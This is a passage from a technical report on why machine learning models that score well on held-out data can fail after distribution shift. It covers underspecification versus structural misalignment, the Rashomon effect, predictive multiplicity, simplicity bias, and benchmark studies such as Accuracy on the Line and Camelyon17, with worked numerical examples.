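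More recent experiments found large differences even when the shift in data was not targeted. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compared 278 networks that differed only in the random seed used in the first stage of training and were then fine-tuned on another task. Among networks whose losses at the end of the first stage were within 5% of each other, accuracy on data unlike the fine-tuning data varied 7.2-fold. Networks with a lower loss tended to do somewhat better, but only 2 of the 27 with the lowest loss were among those that generalised well, about the proportion expected from random selection.

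### The missing cases

In the colour-and-shape example of structural misalignment, the two cues sometimes conflicted, so the training data could distinguish between them. If they had never conflicted, a rule based on colour and a rule based on shape would have made the same predictions on every training picture, and both would have fit any amount of such data equally well.

D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of gap a lack of positivity, a term from causal inference. To learn a drug's effect from hospital records, researchers need some patients of every kind who received it and some who did not, and the hospital in the radiotherapy example had only the first group. When a problem is underspecified, the data likewise lack the cases that would distinguish the rules. The dose records contained no patient for whom the scales disagreed, and the early epidemic data contained no days on which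 a large part of the population had already been infected.

Teney and colleagues describe a set of photographs in which birds appear in nature and cars appear in cities. A classifier can get the labels right by recognising either the object or the background. A picture of a bird in a street would show which of these it had learned, but the training set may not contain one. Someone has to specify that the label refers to the object. They also point out that a general preference for shape over colour or texture would not be enough, because colour and texture can matter more for recognising traffic signs or outlining tissue in a medical scan.

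The cases that distinguish two classifiers may be rare in P rather than absent. If the classifiers disagree on 0.1% of pictures from P, their error rates on P can differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, which a test set of 10,000 pictures would probably not detect. If pictures of that kind make up half of Q, the error rates on Q could differ by 50 percentage points. Collecting more data from P can help when these pictures are rare, because a million pictures would contain about 1,000 of them. If P excludes them, developers have to look for them elsewhere or build the missing knowledge into the pipeline.

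### Overfitting and the wrong model class

Overfitting, where a predictor partly memorises its training examples, also comes from too much freedom in choosing a predictor, but held-out validation reveals it. The dose programs did not overfit, since their records contained no noise and each program was perfect on held-out patients. More data from P generally reduces overfitting but does not reduce the dose program's ambiguity.

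A model class can also be too limited to contain a good predictor, which statisticians call misspecification. If a disease has a long delay between infection and infectiousness, the SIR model may describe it badly whatever the values of β and D. D'Amour and colleagues generated their simulated data with the same SIR equations they fitted, so misspecification was not the problem. The model class contained the correct parameters, but the training data fit other parameters about equally well.

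Adding features is the usual remedy for a model class that is too simple, but it can make underspecification worse. Epidemiologists can add a delay, several age groups or infection from the dead. Each addition may make the model more realistic, but it also adds unknowns, and Melikechi and colleagues warn that too many features can make estimates unreliable early in an outbreak. In the Ebola models, including infection from the dead meant estimating two transmission rates and the time to burial instead of a single transmission rate.

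### The Rashomon effect and predictive multiplicity

Statisticians knew long before 2020 that many models can fit the same data. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. He was concerned with explanation, because if several models predict equally well but give different accounts of how the data arose, a researcher cannot trust any one account. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, restates that researchers who try to model how the data arose could not tell which model had generated them.

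The Rashomon set closely resembles F*. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as all models in a class whose error on a given dataset is within ε of a reference model's error. The set includes models that the pipeline would never find, whereas F* contains only those it could return. The definition also doesn't involve a deployment distribution, so a Rashomon set can be large even if all its members would work equally well in deployment.

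In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) define a problem as having predictive multiplicity if models with nearly the same training error give conflicting predictions for some of the training examples. The prediction a person receives can therefore depend on which model is chosen. In their simplest case, 100 examples fall into four groups of 25, and the best linear classifiers can get any three groups right but not all four. This gives four classifiers with 75% accuracy, each wrong on a different group. Any two of them disagree on 50 examples, and every example is classified correctly by three of them and incorrectly by the fourth.

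They also found substantial conflict in real data. In records used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for over 17% of people. The choice among all models within that margin affected the predictions for 44% of people. This matters to someone awaiting a decision even if the model is never used on a new population.

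Predictive multiplicity and underspecification can each occur without the other. On more examples from the same population, the four classifiers will conflict about individuals but have the same error rate, so their overall accuracy in deployment will be as expected. The dose programs agree on every patient in the records, so they show no predictive multiplicity, yet they differ drastically once a scale fails. Marx and colleagues also proved that a model within the margin disagrees with the best model on a share of training examples no greater than twice the best model's error rate plus ε. If the best model is wrong 5% of the time and ε is 1%, the two models can disagree on at most 11% of the examples. High accuracy therefore limits predictive multiplicity on the training data, but the bound does not carry over to data from Q.

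*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that models in a Rashomon set remain close to the best available after a small covariate shift. This is compatible with the random-feature result, in which a small shift tripled one model's risk, because a shift can be small compared with the length of an input and still change the population considerably. In the linear version above, the shift was only 1.4% of an input's length but 1.4 standard deviations in the one direction that mattered. By contrast, if P and Q differ in only 1% of their probability, no predictor's error rate can change by more than one percentage point.

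Papers use these terms differently. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites Breiman, Marx and colleagues, and D'Amour and colleagues together as describing one phenomenon. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) distinguishes the Rashomon effect, the existence of many good models, from multiplicity, which it defines as any difference in those models' behaviour that has real consequences. That definition is broad enough to include differences in deployment.

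Research on the Rashomon effect has also begun to test models outside their training conditions. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) used formal checks to confirm that five policies, or rules for choosing a series of actions, behaved identically in a task with five jobs. When the task grew to between six and ten jobs, the policies behaved differently and succeeded at different rates, so in this report's terms the training task had left them underspecified.

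## How to tell the two failures apart

A developer whose predictor does badly on new data can train more copies with the same pipeline and compare them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* predicts that the copies will all fail in the same way if the cause is structural misalignment. If the cause is underspecification, they should score alike on held-out data but differ on the new data.

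*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports a clear case of the second result in six copies of a speech recogniser that differed only in their random seed. The copies' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, but spanned 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of clips from volunteers. None of the copies had trained badly, and their held-out scores did not predict which would do best on Common Voice. If all six had done equally badly on Common Voice, that would have suggested structural misalignment, though the evidence would have been weaker.

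### Changing how reliable shape is

In the colour-and-shape example, colour was right for 90% of pictures in training and 10% in deployment, while shape was right for 75% in both. We can replace the 75% with a variable share s, the same in both settings, and leave everything else unchanged.

| s | Colour rule, held-out | Shape rule, held-out | Colour rule, deployment | Shape rule, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
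| 75% | 90% | 75% | 10% | 75% |
| 85% | 90% | 85% | 10% | 85% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 95% | 90% | 95% | 10% | 95% |

Below 90%, the problem is structural. The colour rule has the best held-out score, so every well-trained copy uses the colour rule and fails in deployment. Above 90%, the shape rule has the best held-out score and also works in deployment, so a pipeline that finds the best rule has no problem.

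When colour and shape are each right in exactly 90% of training pictures, they conflict in 18% of them, and each is right in half of those conflicts. A copy could follow colour, follow shape, or choose at random when the two conflict, and its held-out accuracy would be 90% in every case. In deployment, the copy that follows colour would be right 10% of the time, the one that follows shape 90%, and the one that chooses at random 50%.

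Fokoué ran a similar simulation but instead varied how often colour agreed with the label in training, from 50% to 98%, and reversed that relationship in deployment. A rule based on shape was right about 85% of the time throughout. As colour's agreement with the label rose, the predictor from standard training relied more on colour, and at 98% it was right in only 14% of deployment cases. Colour alone would have been right in 2%, so the predictor apparently still made some use of shape.

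### A tie within the margin of error

A developer has to estimate these accuracies from a finite test set. When two rules are tested on the same pictures, only the pictures on which they conflict contribute to the difference in accuracy. With 1,000 test pictures, the standard error of that difference near the tie at 90% is √(0.18 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. The gap has to be roughly twice that before the test can reliably show which rule is better, so it can't reliably distinguish colour from shape for any s between about 87% and 93%. With 100,000 test pictures, this range shrinks to roughly 89.7% to 90.3%.

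The boundary between the two failures is therefore a matter of degree. At s = 89%, the problem is structural by the strict definition, because the colour rule is one point better on P. But if one point falls within the margin ε that defines the near-optimal set, the pipeline is also underspecified.

Copies can disagree here too. If each copy learns from its own sample of 1,000 pictures, shape will look like the better cue in about 22% of the samples. If the copies all learn from the same sample, they share its chance patterns and may all agree. The simulations in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* show that variation between seeds also increases the evidence needed to call one model better than another.

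### When every copy learns the same cue

Copies can all agree even though other rules fit the data equally well, as in the dose example when every run starts from zero. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied when this happens, using artificial data in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. They counted a feature as simpler if a boundary based on it needed fewer straight pieces to separate the classes. Independent runs relied on different features when all were equally simple, but when one was simpler than the rest, every run learned the same boundary, using only that feature.

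The same thing happened with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to identify the class. Shuffling the photographs among the test images did not affect the networks' performance, while shuffling the digits reduced it to chance.

In another dataset, Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature, so that a rule based on it could be at most 95% accurate, while a rule based on the complex features could still reach 100%. The networks relied on the noisy feature anyway. Strictly speaking, this is neither of the two failures, because a better rule for P existed and training did not find it.

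The data alone does not determine this preference. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports networks that do learn the vehicle half of the digit-and-vehicle images. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches) with the newer optimiser Muon on digits with an added spurious pixel. When the pixel was faint, stochastic gradient descent gave the more robust predictor because it learned mainly the digit. When the pixel was bright, it learned mainly the pixel, and Muon did better because it learned both features at once.

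The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The total length is the number of bits needed to state a rule, L, plus the number needed to encode N labels with its help, at D bits per label. Shape replaces colour once

N > (L_shape − L_colour) / (D_colour − D_shape)

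Encoding a label takes 0.469 bits if the cue is right 90% of the time and 0.286 bits if it is right 95% of the time. Suppose the shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to state than the colour rule. The switch to shape then happens at about 5,500 pictures if s = 95% and at about 31,000 if s = 91%. If s = 90%, the denominator is zero and the switch never happens, so every copy would follow colour however much data the developer collected.

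This calculation considers only rules that use a single cue, whereas real networks shift gradually from one cue to another. Even so, the predicted switching points correlated strongly (0.976) with those Marty and colleagues observed in networks trained on coloured digits. They also tested the structural case, using watermarks that predicted the label better than the digit did but took many examples to learn. Networks relied on the digit when they had a moderate amount of data and stopped relying on it as the data grew.

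### Geometric and statistical skew

Simplicity does not explain every case. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studied tasks in which a straight boundary based on shape predicts the label perfectly, while colour predicts it for most training examples but not all. Models trained in the standard way still relied on colour, for two reasons.

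They call the first geometric skew. It affects the max-margin classifier, which gives each feature a weight and uses the smallest weights that score every training example at least 1 on the correct side. Suppose the hardest training picture has a shape measurement of 1, and colour adds or subtracts 2 times its weight. Using shape alone requires a weight of 1. But few training pictures have the wrong colour, and a small group is less likely to include very hard cases, so suppose the hardest of these has a shape measurement of 4. Weights of 0.4 on shape and 0.3 on colour are now enough:

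- hardest picture with the usual colour: 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1
- hardest picture with the wrong colour: 0.4 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = 1

The sum of squared weights falls from 1 to 0.25, so the classifier uses colour. In deployment, a picture with a shape measurement of 1 and the wrong colour scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the classifier mislabels it.

Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed that fitting more digits or photographs takes larger weights, as the argument requires. They also trained a max-margin classifier to predict obesity from 581 people whose use of public transport matched the label and 10 for whom it did not. The classifier was right for 99.5% of test cases where the two matched and 57.2% of those where they did not. Its accuracy on new people with the same mix as the training set would be about 98.8%, just below the 100% achieved by a classifier trained on the original, unbiased data.

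The skew can also arise from a cue that nobody would notice. In a set of cat and dog photographs, the researchers tinted about 20 of 18,000 training images green and the rest blue, regardless of the animal, so tint did not predict the label. A network's accuracy fell by at least 20 points when all the test images were green. The difference between the blue and green channels contained a copy of the picture, which was inverted in the green images.

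Statistical skew comes from gradient descent itself. Take the simplest case, where shape and colour are each +1 or −1, shape is always right and colour is right with probability p. The max-margin classifier ignores colour here. Gradient descent does not, because its first steps push the colour weight up in proportion to 2p − 1, and later steps become tiny as the loss shrinks. For an exponential loss and very small steps, Nagarajan and colleagues derived the weights after training time t:

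w_shape + w_colour = ln(1 + 2pt)

w_shape − w_colour = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

With p = 0.9, the colour weight is 46% of the shape weight at t = 10, 17% at t = 1,000 and 8% at t = 1,000,000. The colour weight never shrinks, and the shape weight outgrows it very slowly. When colour and shape are as strong as in training, shape decides every case, so an error in this simple example requires a stronger colour or a weaker shape. At t = 1,000, colour would have to be about six times as strong as in training.

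To isolate this effect in neural networks, the researchers made two versions of each digit in a set of 30,000, one with the matching colour cue and one with the non-matching cue. They then duplicated the matching versions until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication leaves the geometry unchanged, but networks trained on the duplicated set lost more accuracy when the cue changed than networks trained on the balanced set.

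*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a related condition for which feature a network learns first. If the spurious feature is right in a share α of the training examples, the network learns it first when its strength multiplied by 2α − 1 exceeds the strength of the right feature. If colour is right in 90% of the examples, it has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as shape to be learned first.

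Both skews come from the data and the training method, so retraining with a new seed should not remove them. Nagarajan and colleagues averaged their results over at least five runs, which shows a common tendency but not how closely the runs agreed.

### What a lack of spread can hide

Teney and colleagues showed that copies can agree even when other rules are available. They built images from four tiles (a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle), and in training all four matched the label. Copies trained the standard way were right 99.8% of the time when only the handwritten digit was informative, and about 50% when only one of the other tiles was. They then trained eight models together and penalised them for relying on the same features. After fine-tuning, the best model for each of the other tiles was right 90.9% of the time on house numbers, 81.4% on clothing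 and 67.4% on vehicles.

Their experiment on tumour images shows that the result also depends on which part of the pipeline the developer reruns. Earlier researchers had trained whole networks with ten seeds and found very different accuracy at new hospitals. Teney and colleagues froze one of those networks and retrained only the final classifier, which was right 68.4% of the time at the test hospitals, with almost no variation between seeds. When they forced 12 classifiers to use different features, accuracy varied again, with some classifiers doing better than before and others worse. With a further constraint that kept those features realistic, the best classifier averaged 81.6%, but identifying it required labelled images from new hospitals.

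How much models disagree also depends on the source of randomness. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 models and varied one source at a time. Changing the starting weights often produced more disagreement than changing the data order or which units were randomly switched off during training (dropout).

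More copies are not always necessary. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a few models could closely approximate the disagreement among roughly two million if they covered all the important sources of variation. But that result concerns conflicting predictions about individuals, and a developer rarely knows all the sources of variation that matter for a new population.

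Spread between copies with equal held-out scores is therefore good evidence of underspecification, but a lack of spread does not rule it out. So D'Amour and colleagues treat retraining with new seeds as a conservative indicator of how much near-optimal models differ.

### What the diagnosis changes

The two failures also differ in whether repairing them lowers held-out accuracy. Suppose the developer adds a constraint that stops the predictor from using colour. At s = 75%, this lowers held-out accuracy by 15 points, and some such loss is unavoidable in any structural case. At s = 90%, held-out accuracy stays the same, because the constraint only removes some of the tied rules. In a practical example, D'Amour and colleagues removed the timestamps from the inputs of a model that predicts kidney injury, and it was just as accurate on held-out patients.

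This gives developers a second test, which they can use even when all the copies agree. If they constrain the predictor and its held-out accuracy stays the same, the data allowed another rule. A drop is harder to interpret, because the constrained predictor may need more data to learn shape well, or the constraint may make training harder. In the four-tile experiment, Teney and colleagues' models scored lower on most tiles under the constraints and improved once the researchers relaxed them for fine-tuning.

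The result also depends on the model class. All four tiles matched the label perfectly, but the small networks in that experiment could correctly classify only 68.6% of the vehicle tiles, even when trained on data where only those tiles were informative. Requiring those networks to rely on the vehicle would lower their held-out accuracy by about 31 points, so in practice the problem is structural for them, although a network that recognised cars and trucks perfectly would lose no accuracy.

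## Why held-out validation reveals neither failure

Developers usually accept or reject a predictor on its held-out score, and that score leaves its behaviour in deployment open. The argument has four premises:

1. A held-out score estimates the risk on the training distribution P and nothing else.
2. The pipeline could return several predictors whose risks on P are practically equal.
3. Some of those predictors have very different risks on the deployment distribution Q.
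4. The pipeline chooses among them by held-out score alone.

It follows that validation does not settle how the chosen predictor will behave on Q.

Held-out examples come from P, so their average loss can only estimate the risk on P. Most pipelines choose between candidates using that estimate alone, although developers can add other tests. The remaining premises are that predictors tie on P and that tied predictors differ on Q. Whether both hold depends on P and Q. They do hold for the dose programs, which differed only after the bed scale broke.

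A standard bound shows how much a held-out score guarantees by itself. If acc_P(f) and acc_Q(f) are a predictor's accuracies on the two distributions, then

|acc_P(f) − acc_Q(f)| ≤ d(P, Q)

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. If d is 0.3, a held-out accuracy of 95% is compatible with a deployment accuracy anywhere from 65% to 100%, and two predictors that tie at 95% could be at opposite ends of that range. A developer would also need data from Q to estimate d.

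### What a larger test set changes

More held-out data give a more precise estimate of the risk on P. Suppose both cues in the colour-and-shape example are right in 90% of training pictures. With a million held-out pictures, we could estimate each rule's accuracy to within 0.06 percentage points, but the two rules would still be 80 points apart in deployment. If half the copies follow colour and half follow shape, the copy with the best validation score is equally likely to follow either. Cross-validation, which rotates the held-out part through the whole dataset, has the same limit because every part comes from P.

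Under structural misalignment, a larger held-out set makes a developer more likely to choose the wrong rule. Suppose the shape rule is right in only 85% of training pictures and the colour rule in 90%, but the colour rule fails in deployment. A developer who compares the two on 100 held-out pictures will prefer shape by luck about 14% of the time. With 400 pictures this falls to 1.6%, and with 1,000 to about 0.03%.

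### Accuracy on the line

Although a held-out score could mislead, in many experiments it has been a very good guide to accuracy on shifted data. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and ran over 100,000 evaluations of them and their training checkpoints. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a picture by finding similar training pictures, to large neural networks, and they differed in settings, training time, amount of data and random seed. The researchers plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted test set against its accuracy on held-out data.

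They used the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy with the point on the standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. If Φ⁻¹ stands for this conversion, the models lay close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(acc_Q) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(acc_P) + b

The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

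| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small pictures in ten classes | CIFAR-10.2, collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet, photographs in many classes | ImageNet-V2, collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
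| Computer-rendered objects | The same kind of objects with new lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained networks | Photographs from new camera traps | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks trained from scratch | Photographs from new camera traps | 63 | 0.536 |

Accuracy usually fell on the shifted data, but by an amount that could be predicted from accuracy on the original data. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, changing a model's settings, stopping its training early or giving it less data changed both accuracies but preserved the linear relationship between them. In earlier studies, many methods designed to make models robust did no better than standard training on several of these shifts.

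Where such a trend is tight, predictors that tie on P also nearly tie on Q, which contradicts the third premise. The predictor with the best held-out score is also about the best on Q, so there is no structural misalignment. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for some of these shifts, held-out accuracy determines shifted accuracy to within one percentage point for models trained in the standard way on P alone. A developer facing such a shift could choose a model by held-out accuracy.

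They also describe a simple setting in which a line has to appear. Two equally common classes form round clouds of points in d dimensions, with centres μ and −μ and spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has the accuracy

acc_P = Φ(θ·μ / (σ|θ|))

where Φ reverses the probit conversion. The shift multiplies the centres by α and the spread by γ. It also moves one centre a distance β in a random direction Δ and the other centre the same distance the opposite way. The new accuracy is

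acc_Q = Φ((α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / (γσ|θ|))

Converting both sides to the probit scale gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_Q) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc_P) + β θ·Δ / (γσ|θ|)

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second is small when d is large, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to θ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a held-out accuracy of 90% becomes about 82%, and 99% becomes about 95%. If β = 0.5, σ = 1 and d = 100,000, the second term rarely changes these figures by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

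In the random-feature example described earlier, a small shift tripled one model's risk and barely affected another's because D'Amour and colleagues chose the shift to target a particular model. That doesn't contradict the trend here, where Δ is independent of the classifier. Miller and colleagues note that the trend can break down if someone chooses Δ with knowledge of the models. A change in a spurious cue can resemble a targeted shift even if nobody chose it, because models trained on the same data tend to rely on the same cue, and reversing that cue works against all of them.

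### Exceptions in the same experiments

Miller and colleagues report several shifts where accuracy on the shifted data does not follow a linear trend with held-out accuracy. The clearest is in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which models must detect breast cancer that has spread. The training images come from some hospitals and the shifted test images from another, with different staining and imaging methods. Among models with a held-out accuracy of 95%, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

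The wide variation remained after the researchers averaged each model over ten training runs, so differences between runs of the same model did not fully explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the relationship. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters training images to add variety, reduced the variation but did not remove it.

Adding artificial fog to CIFAR-10 images produced a tight line, but adding random noise independently to each pixel gave an R² of only 0.44. When the researchers gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the images, R² rose to 0.93. Their theory predicts this difference, because the line depends on the shift preserving the shape of the data's spread. Developers cannot yet use the theory to predict which real shifts will behave like fog and which like independent noise.

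Miller and colleagues suggest that a developer who has found a linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on several shifts can reasonably expect one on a similar shift. Finding that relationship requires labelled data from outside P, so held-out validation alone does not provide this reassurance.

### When better held-out scores go with worse results

The Camelyon17 results show held-out accuracy failing to predict accuracy elsewhere, as underspecification would lead one to expect. Structural misalignment should produce a downward trend. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such trends in the same tissue images. (ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution, meaning data from P and data from elsewhere.)

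They took ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, for between one and ten epochs (passes through the training data). Repeating this with ten retraining seeds gave 1,000 classifiers. Accuracy at the new hospital differed among the ten networks. For nearly every network, the classifiers that did better on held-out images did worse at the new hospital, and the number of epochs accounted for most of this pattern.

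The differences in held-out accuracy were small, so the researchers repeated the retraining with a penalty that pushed 24 classifiers at a time to rely on different features. These classifiers covered a much wider range of held-out accuracy and made the downward trend obvious. For some networks, accuracy at the new hospital rose with held-out accuracy up to a point and then fell, so a developer who kept improving the held-out score would eventually have made the classifier less accurate there.

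Teney and colleagues then showed how a study could miss this trade-off. They plotted only the standard classifiers trained for ten epochs, with all ten networks on one plot. The downward trends disappeared, leaving a vertical band of classifiers with similar held-out scores but different results at the new hospital. An earlier large study had reported such a band for this dataset. Teney and colleagues similarly criticize studies that keep only the models with top held-out scores. Those models cover too narrow a range to show a trade-off, and the discarded ones may include the best models for the new data.

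The same study also found inverse trends between held-out accuracy and accuracy on shifted data, to varying degrees, in four of five datasets other than Camelyon17. In two of these, a set of bird photographs and a set of research papers from different years, the epoch with the best held-out accuracy was often not the one that did best on the shifted data. Developers routinely use held-out accuracy to choose when to stop training, so validation can favour the wrong predictor even within a single training run.

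Their explanation matches the earlier account of structural misalignment. They prove for a linear model that adding a spurious feature can lower the risk on P and raise it on Q. They also note that methods with extra built-in knowledge of the task have beaten both the best held-out accuracy and the best new-hospital accuracy from their own experiments. The conflict on Camelyon17 is therefore a property of the models they trained, and a different class of models might avoid it. They do not claim to know how common such conflicts are.

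### Memorised label errors

Wrong training labels can make models that are more accurate on the training distribution less accurate on a different one. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) labelled handwritten digits as below five or not, flipped some of the labels at random, and coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label. They trained small networks until these fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, and tested them on correctly labelled digits with a weaker link between colour and label. When few training labels were wrong, networks that did better on the training distribution also did better on these test digits, but when more were wrong, they did worse.

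The same happened with satellite images in which the region of the world partly predicted what the image showed. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned more than 400 networks under three conditions:

- With correct labels, the trend was upward.
- With noisy labels that the networks had memorised completely, the trend was downward.
- With noisy labels that the networks had not fully memorised, the trend was upward but weaker than with correct labels.

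The reversal in these datasets also required the spurious link. The noise rate for the satellite images was 50%, far higher than a developer would knowingly accept, so the experiment shows that the reversal can happen but provides little evidence of how often it does.

A network cannot use the right feature to memorise a wrong label, because that feature indicates the true class, so it has to use irrelevant features, which Sanyal and colleagues call nuisance features. Giving small weights to many of them does little harm on P, but a shift can move all of them together. Suppose a classifier has learned a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 nuisance features. It gives a picture a score of 2, and any score above 0 means the correct class. If deployment moves the nuisance features by an average of 0.5 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5, to −3, and the classifier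 gets the picture wrong. With only 20 such features, the score would fall by 1 and the classifier would still be right.

Sanyal and colleagues proved a general version for linear classifiers. Their lower bound on the chance of an error grows with the number of nuisance features the classifier uses and with its weights on them. If the features in the example vary independently around their average shift with a standard deviation of 1, the lower bound is 98.9%.

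More data made this worse in their simulations, which had one useful feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels. Larger training sets contained more wrong labels to memorise, and the classifier put weight on more nuisance features. Accuracy on P still rose while accuracy on the shifted data fell, so a developer watching only the held-out score would have seen steady progress.

### Benchmarks that leave the cue intact

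An upward trend may also reflect the shifted test set more than the models. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular robustness benchmarks do not change spurious cues in a way that hurts the models relying on them. According to their group's 2024 workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test can expose reliance on a cue only if the cue's link with the label reverses in the shifted data or becomes sufficiently weak relative to the noise. When that happens, the strong upward trend disappears.

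The colour-and-shape example shows why. Let shape be right in 75% of pictures everywhere, let colour be right in 90% of training pictures, and let c be the share of shifted pictures in which colour is right. Consider predictors that follow colour in some share w of the conflicts between the cues and follow shape in the rest. Their accuracies are

acc_P = 0.75 + 0.15w

acc_Q = 0.75 + (c − 0.75)w

Every such predictor lies on a straight line with slope (c − 0.75)/0.15, which is positive whenever colour is still the better cue in the shifted data.

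| Share of conflicts decided by colour (w) | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy if c = 80% | Accuracy if c = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 82.5% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 10% |

If colour's agreement with the label fell only from 90% to 80% in a benchmark, models with higher held-out accuracy would always score higher on the benchmark too. A researcher could conclude that raising held-out accuracy makes a model more robust, even though the top model uses colour alone and would fail if the relationship between colour and label reversed. Testing at more hospitals would likewise fail to reveal a model's reliance on chest tubes, because that cue would remain intact there.

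Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading benchmarks and found that most still show an upward trend. The audit covered datasets from two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). The researchers therefore recommend benchmarks without the trend. They suggest looking for natural events that disrupt a cue, such as a pandemic, and advise against averaging results over several datasets.

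An upward trend on these benchmarks gives no reason to think the models ignore spurious cues, so it should not reassure a developer who expects a particular cue to change. A defender of the original finding could still fairly argue that the benchmarks suggest how often to expect trouble. Many of them come from real cameras, regions and hospitals, and if their shifts rarely disturb a spurious cue, perhaps ordinary deployment rarely does either.

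### Averages that hide reversed groups

Even when models with better held-out scores also do better on the shifted data overall, this trend may not hold for every kind of case. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for groups of test examples where the trend reverses. Their method, OODSelect, needs no information about patients or pictures beyond the correct labels.

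The researchers train hundreds or thousands of varied models on P and record which shifted test examples each one classifies correctly. They choose a subset size and give every example a weight between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to make the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples as negative as possible, with a penalty that keeps the total weight close to the chosen size. They use 60% of the models to find the subset and 20% to tune the search, and measure the correlation on the remaining 20%.

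For each test set, the table shows the largest reported subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column gives the rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few extreme models.

| Shifted test set | Examples | Correlation on all examples | Size of reversed subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new institution | 71,433 | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
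| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Objects from a new photo collection | 2,656 | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife at a new camera location | 6,122 | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

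In the most striking result, models had to decide whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. The researchers trained them on four collections and tested them on a fifth, from a single institution. On a subset of 45,000 X-rays, 63% of the total, the rank correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the subset was −0.93, so the models with the best held-out accuracy were close to the worst on the subset. On a subset of 55,000, which the paper gives as 75% of the total, the reversal was much weaker, and only some of the best models were among the worst.

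The rank correlation is positive for hospital 5 and the sketches, so a few unusual models probably account for the reversal there, but Salaudeen and colleagues say their conclusions are the same with rank correlations.

A correlation also shows the direction of a trend but not its size. Suppose each extra point of held-out accuracy comes with a 0.1-point drop in accuracy on 77% of the X-rays and a 2-point rise on the other 23%. Overall accuracy then rises by about 0.4 points, and the loss on the larger group is too small to matter much. Readers can't tell from the correlations alone whether the actual loss is this small or large enough to endanger patients.

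### Does the search create the reversal?

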